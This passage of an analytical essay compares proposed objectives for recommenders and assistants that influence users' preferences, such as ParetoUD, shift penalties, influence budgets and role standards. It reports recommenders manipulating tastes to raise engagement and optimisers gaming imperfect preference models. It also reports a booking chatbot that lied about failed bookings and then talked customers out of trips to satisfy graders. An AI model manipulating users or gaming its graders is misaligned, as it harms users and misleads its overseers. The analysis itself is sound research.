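Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of their own, called ParetoUD, that avoids choosing between versions of a person. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of the policy as judged by version θ, and a version is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. This last condition makes the system do some good where it can, since inaction always passes the first test.

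Every version of Joan presumably wants her boiler to work, so the assistant may call a repairman. It may not steer her towards puzzles, because the Joan who loves her choir would object. The system may not convert Bob either. But the tired Diana vetoes the nudge that the energised Diana would be grateful for, so the trainer can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers who find no permissible action should ask whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* objects that in practice the rule would probably recommend inaction much of the time.

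The rule also gives a veto to versions of the person who will never exist. A more persuasive system could turn Joan into a wider range of people, some of them very strange, and each of these possible Joans can block help that all the others want. The more a system is able to change people, the less the rule lets it do for them, even if it doesn't aim to change anyone. That may be the right policy for a dangerous system, but it makes the rule a poor guide to building a helpful one.

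The rule lets the assistant frighten Charlie. Every version of him thinks drinking two units is better than drinking one, and none of them counts the added anxiety against the assistant, because each judges both outcomes from its own level of anxiety. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that people in their model can score what happens to them but cannot directly score being turned from one version into another, a gap that may explain the outcome. The original Charlie might object strongly to being scared into better habits, but he has no way to express that in the model.

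The rule also sets a low standard when inaction is harmful, as it would be for a news feed that shows clickbait by default.

### Penalising shifts in taste

Instead of forbidding influence, developers could make it expensive. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tried this on the simulated users whose tastes a far-sighted recommender had moved into one profitable region. They scored each item a user picked by how well it suited three different tastes:

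r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(u_t^rnd)

Here r(u) is the engagement the item would produce in someone with taste *u*. The first term uses the user's current taste, the second her original taste, and the third the taste she would have developed by then under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count, and in the experiment all three counted equally. The objective penalises a shift in taste only if the recommender then shows her items that suit the new taste better than the other two tastes.

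| Recommender | Engagement by current taste | By original taste | By taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept users' tastes much closer to where they began and to where they would have drifted naturally. Its engagement also fell by about 30 per cent, to below that of the ordinary short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The recommender was trained to improve the scores in the last two columns, so the gains there show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence that users were better off.

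Nobody can observe the tastes a real person would have had under other recommendations, so a company would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 short histories of simulated users' choices to predict their tastes. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but its errors were largest for the manipulative recommender. That recommender scored −1.09 when judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, but the model estimated 2.05. Training an optimiser against such a model can therefore reward shifts in taste that the model fails to detect.

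The penalty also treats good and bad shifts alike. It applies both to a service that introduces someone to music he comes to love and to one that gets him hooked on outrage. Random recommendations are an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, because people acquire tastes from whatever they happen to see.

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and co-authors proposed in the same year, aim to stop a system from reasoning about the routes through which it could manipulate people. Joan might rate a suggestion highly because she enjoys the puzzle, or because earlier suggestions taught her to enjoy puzzles. Roughly, the objective rewards the system in the first case but not the second. Carroll and colleagues consider this similar to the natural-shifts objective, and if so, it would fail Derek in the same way. It also removes only the reward for changing people, so a recommender that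 ignores how tastes develop may still narrow them as a by-product. Carroll and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that systems of this kind can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* treats influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and tries to limit how far and how fast it goes. The system works to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate this, but may use only policies that keep within certain bounds. To measure influence, the paper compares the person's average preference state under the system's policy π with her average state under a baseline policy π₀:

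Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where *d* is some measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*, and Δ(t) must never exceed a limit δ_max. A generous budget would leave room for a tutor or for Diana's trainer, which the constrained objective does not.

The formula has some odd consequences. The paper presents δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole distance from the baseline at time *t*, not the distance moved since the last step, so a system could take a person all the way to the limit in a single step. A lasting change also keeps using up the budget. If *B* is 10 and δ_max is 2, an assistant may shift someone's tastes by 2 at once, but after five steps at that distance it has to return her to the baseline and keep her there, even if the change is that she has come to love jazz.

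Averages can also hide large influences. If a feed is equally likely to push a political moderate far to the left or far to the right, her average position stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero. Comparing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as the constrained objective does, would fix this, but it requires much more knowledge about how people change.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these details. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education. It acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline, though suitable for limiting manipulation, fails people whose preferences would otherwise develop under addiction, violence or discrimination. Companies could also exploit the choice of baseline. If each new version of a feed only has to stay close to the last one, ten releases can change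 users' preferences a lot without any single release exceeding its budget.

The paper adds four further conditions. A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict. When she looks back at the end, she should endorse what happened. The system should not worsen factual errors that shape her preferences. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her options. Joan's assistant would do well on the first condition, because her wishes conflict less now that she has stopped wanting to learn Italian. It meets the second, because she endorses her evenings. It probably meets the third, because it told her nothing false. Only the fourth condition and the limit on influence would count against it, and both depend on numbers that the paper deliberately leaves open.

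### Assistants that hold people to outdated values

A system can also hold people back by remembering them too well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models this with a user, her assistant and a changing society. The assistant keeps a record of her values, and at each step the record closes a fraction λ of its gap to the values she now holds. Because the assistant acts on this record, it pulls her back towards her past with strength α. Experience pulls her with strength *w* towards the values that would serve her best in current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and one leaves out the influence of other people, she ends up behind them by

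v(α + λ) / (λw)

Without the assistant she would be behind by v/w, so the assistant multiplies her lag by 1 + α/λ. At the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, and the lag doubles. If the record updated five times as fast, the lag would be 20 per cent larger than without the assistant.

The user may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as its record resembles their own values, even if both are out of date. When the researchers simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions, users with a weak pull from their assistants (α = 0.1) soon recovered, but those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

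The paper contains no data about real people, and its finding of some lag follows from its assumption that assistants pull users towards their past values. It also defines a user's utility by how well her values suit prevailing conditions, although it concedes that people are sometimes right to resist those conditions.

Updating the record faster protects against lock-in, but it also makes engineered preferences harder to stop. An assistant that adopts Joan's new preferences within days also adopts the ones it gave her. This problem does not appear in the model because its assistants gain nothing by changing people. In a system that learns from ratings, fast updating removes the protection that an older record of her preferences would have provided.

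### Records of conditions, and several measures at once

All of these rules score outcomes by somebody's preferences. Developers could instead follow Sen and Nussbaum by recording capabilities, such as whether Joan is healthy, has enough money and can reach her friends. Talking her into contentment would not change this record.

People can game these records too, as governments did when they dropped the long-term unemployed from workforce figures. Capabilities are particularly hard to count because they are things a person could do but may never try. *Constructive Alignment* refers to a technical measure called empowerment, which reflects how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. An assistant could raise this measure by giving Joan fifty ways to rearrange her screen. To prevent that, someone has to decide which outcomes matter, which means a company or a government writes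 a list of what is good for her. If whoever writes the list considers a quiet life or a disability a deficiency, the system will work to correct people who have no complaint.

Using several measures makes gaming harder, but only if the measures fail in different ways. If Joan really feels more satisfied, her new tastes raise every measure based on her feelings, ratings or choices, even after a correction for how she uses the scale. The mix therefore needs at least one measure that her contentment cannot affect.

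How developers combine the measures also matters. Suppose the assistant's score is twice Joan's life rating plus the number of days a week she sees friends. If her rating rises from 7 to 8 but she loses her one weekly walk with a friend, the score rises from 15 to 16. A fixed minimum for each measure would prevent this trade, but the assistant would then have no reason to exceed the minimum, and a weekly walk with a neighbour she dislikes would satisfy it. With many minimums, the assistant may be unable to act without breaching one of them, which is the same problem ParetoUD has.

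A developer could instead leave one measure out of training and use it only for audits. This works until the developer starts choosing between versions of the system by their audit results, because it is then selecting for that measure as well.

Users might supply a second signal themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who choose deliberately whether to start on something but continue on impulse. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works, but the service maximises listening time, and she listens longer to her favourite singer. If she would listen to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 20, she has to turn the singer down more than a third of the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the service. She loses some enjoyment each time she refuses, so refusing is worthwhile only if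 she plans far enough ahead. Shirali proves that an extra signal that takes a little effort, such as a click to show that she does not want this now, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to plan.

That is an easy way to help people whose clicks conflict with their real interests. But the model assumes that those interests stay fixed during a session. Joan would not click such a button, because she wants the puzzles. A company that did not want this information could also make the button hard to find.

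### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have a general assistant meet the standards of its role rather than target preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the assistant should negotiate and agree on those standards, which would differ for a companion, a tutor and a news feed. They still accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale.

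People already judge professionals in this way. A pharmacist who sells a customer medicine she does not need has done wrong, even if she rates him highly. The standards for Joan's assistant might require it to explain at the start how it picks its suggestions, and forbid it to cultivate tastes because they earn good ratings. Breaking those standards would then be wrong even if she was content. Carroll and colleagues also find some hope in the fact that people often help one another in acceptable ways without an agreed theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

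The machine still has to learn the standards. If people or other models grade its conduct, it may learn to satisfy the graders instead. The booking chatbot did something like this when it stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk customers out of their trips. A rule against lying is fairly easy to check, but Joan needed a rule against taking advantage of someone's habits, which is harder to check.

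The negotiators may also have adapted. People who have lived for years with flattering assistants may regard flattery as good manners and agree to a standard that permits it. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could describe a whole society whose collective preferences change, and a society can be in Bob's position too. Including people whom the system affects but does not serve would give partial protection. The members of Joan's choir, for example, lost a singer and got no puzzles in return.

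One advantage of agreed standards over the formulas is that outsiders can read a published standard, argue about it and complain when a system violates it. Each formula also requires a choice, of the starting date, the inaction policy, the ideal self, the weights or the baseline, but the company that earns money from the system will usually make that choice in private.

The table compares the proposals on three possible failures: rewarding or permitting engineered preferences, locking people in, and leaving the system unable to do anything useful. The entries are judgements based on the rules and examples above, assuming that developers apply each proposal as intended.

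| Proposal | Engineered preferences | Lock-in | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Possible, as with Charlie | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | Possible, as with Charlie | To the life without the system | Sometimes |
| No departure from natural shifts | No | To the life without the system | Yes |
| One step ahead | Yes, if they earn reward at once | Yes, as with the converted Bob | No |
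| One ideal set of preferences | Possible | Yes, if the ideal is wrong | No |
| ParetoUD | Possible, as with Charlie | Yes, if any version vetoes a change | Often |
| Penalty on shifts | Less likely | Partly | If the penalty is heavy |
| Path-specific objectives | Possible as a side effect | To the life without the system | Sometimes |
| Bounded influence | Within the budget | If the budget is small | If the budget is small |
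| Faster updating of a user's values | Yes | Less likely | No |
| Capabilities and other records | If the record misses them | If the list is outdated | No |
| Several measures at once | If all the measures miss them | Depends on the measures | If each has a strict minimum |
| Standards for a role | If graders miss them | If the standards are outdated | If the standards are too cautious |
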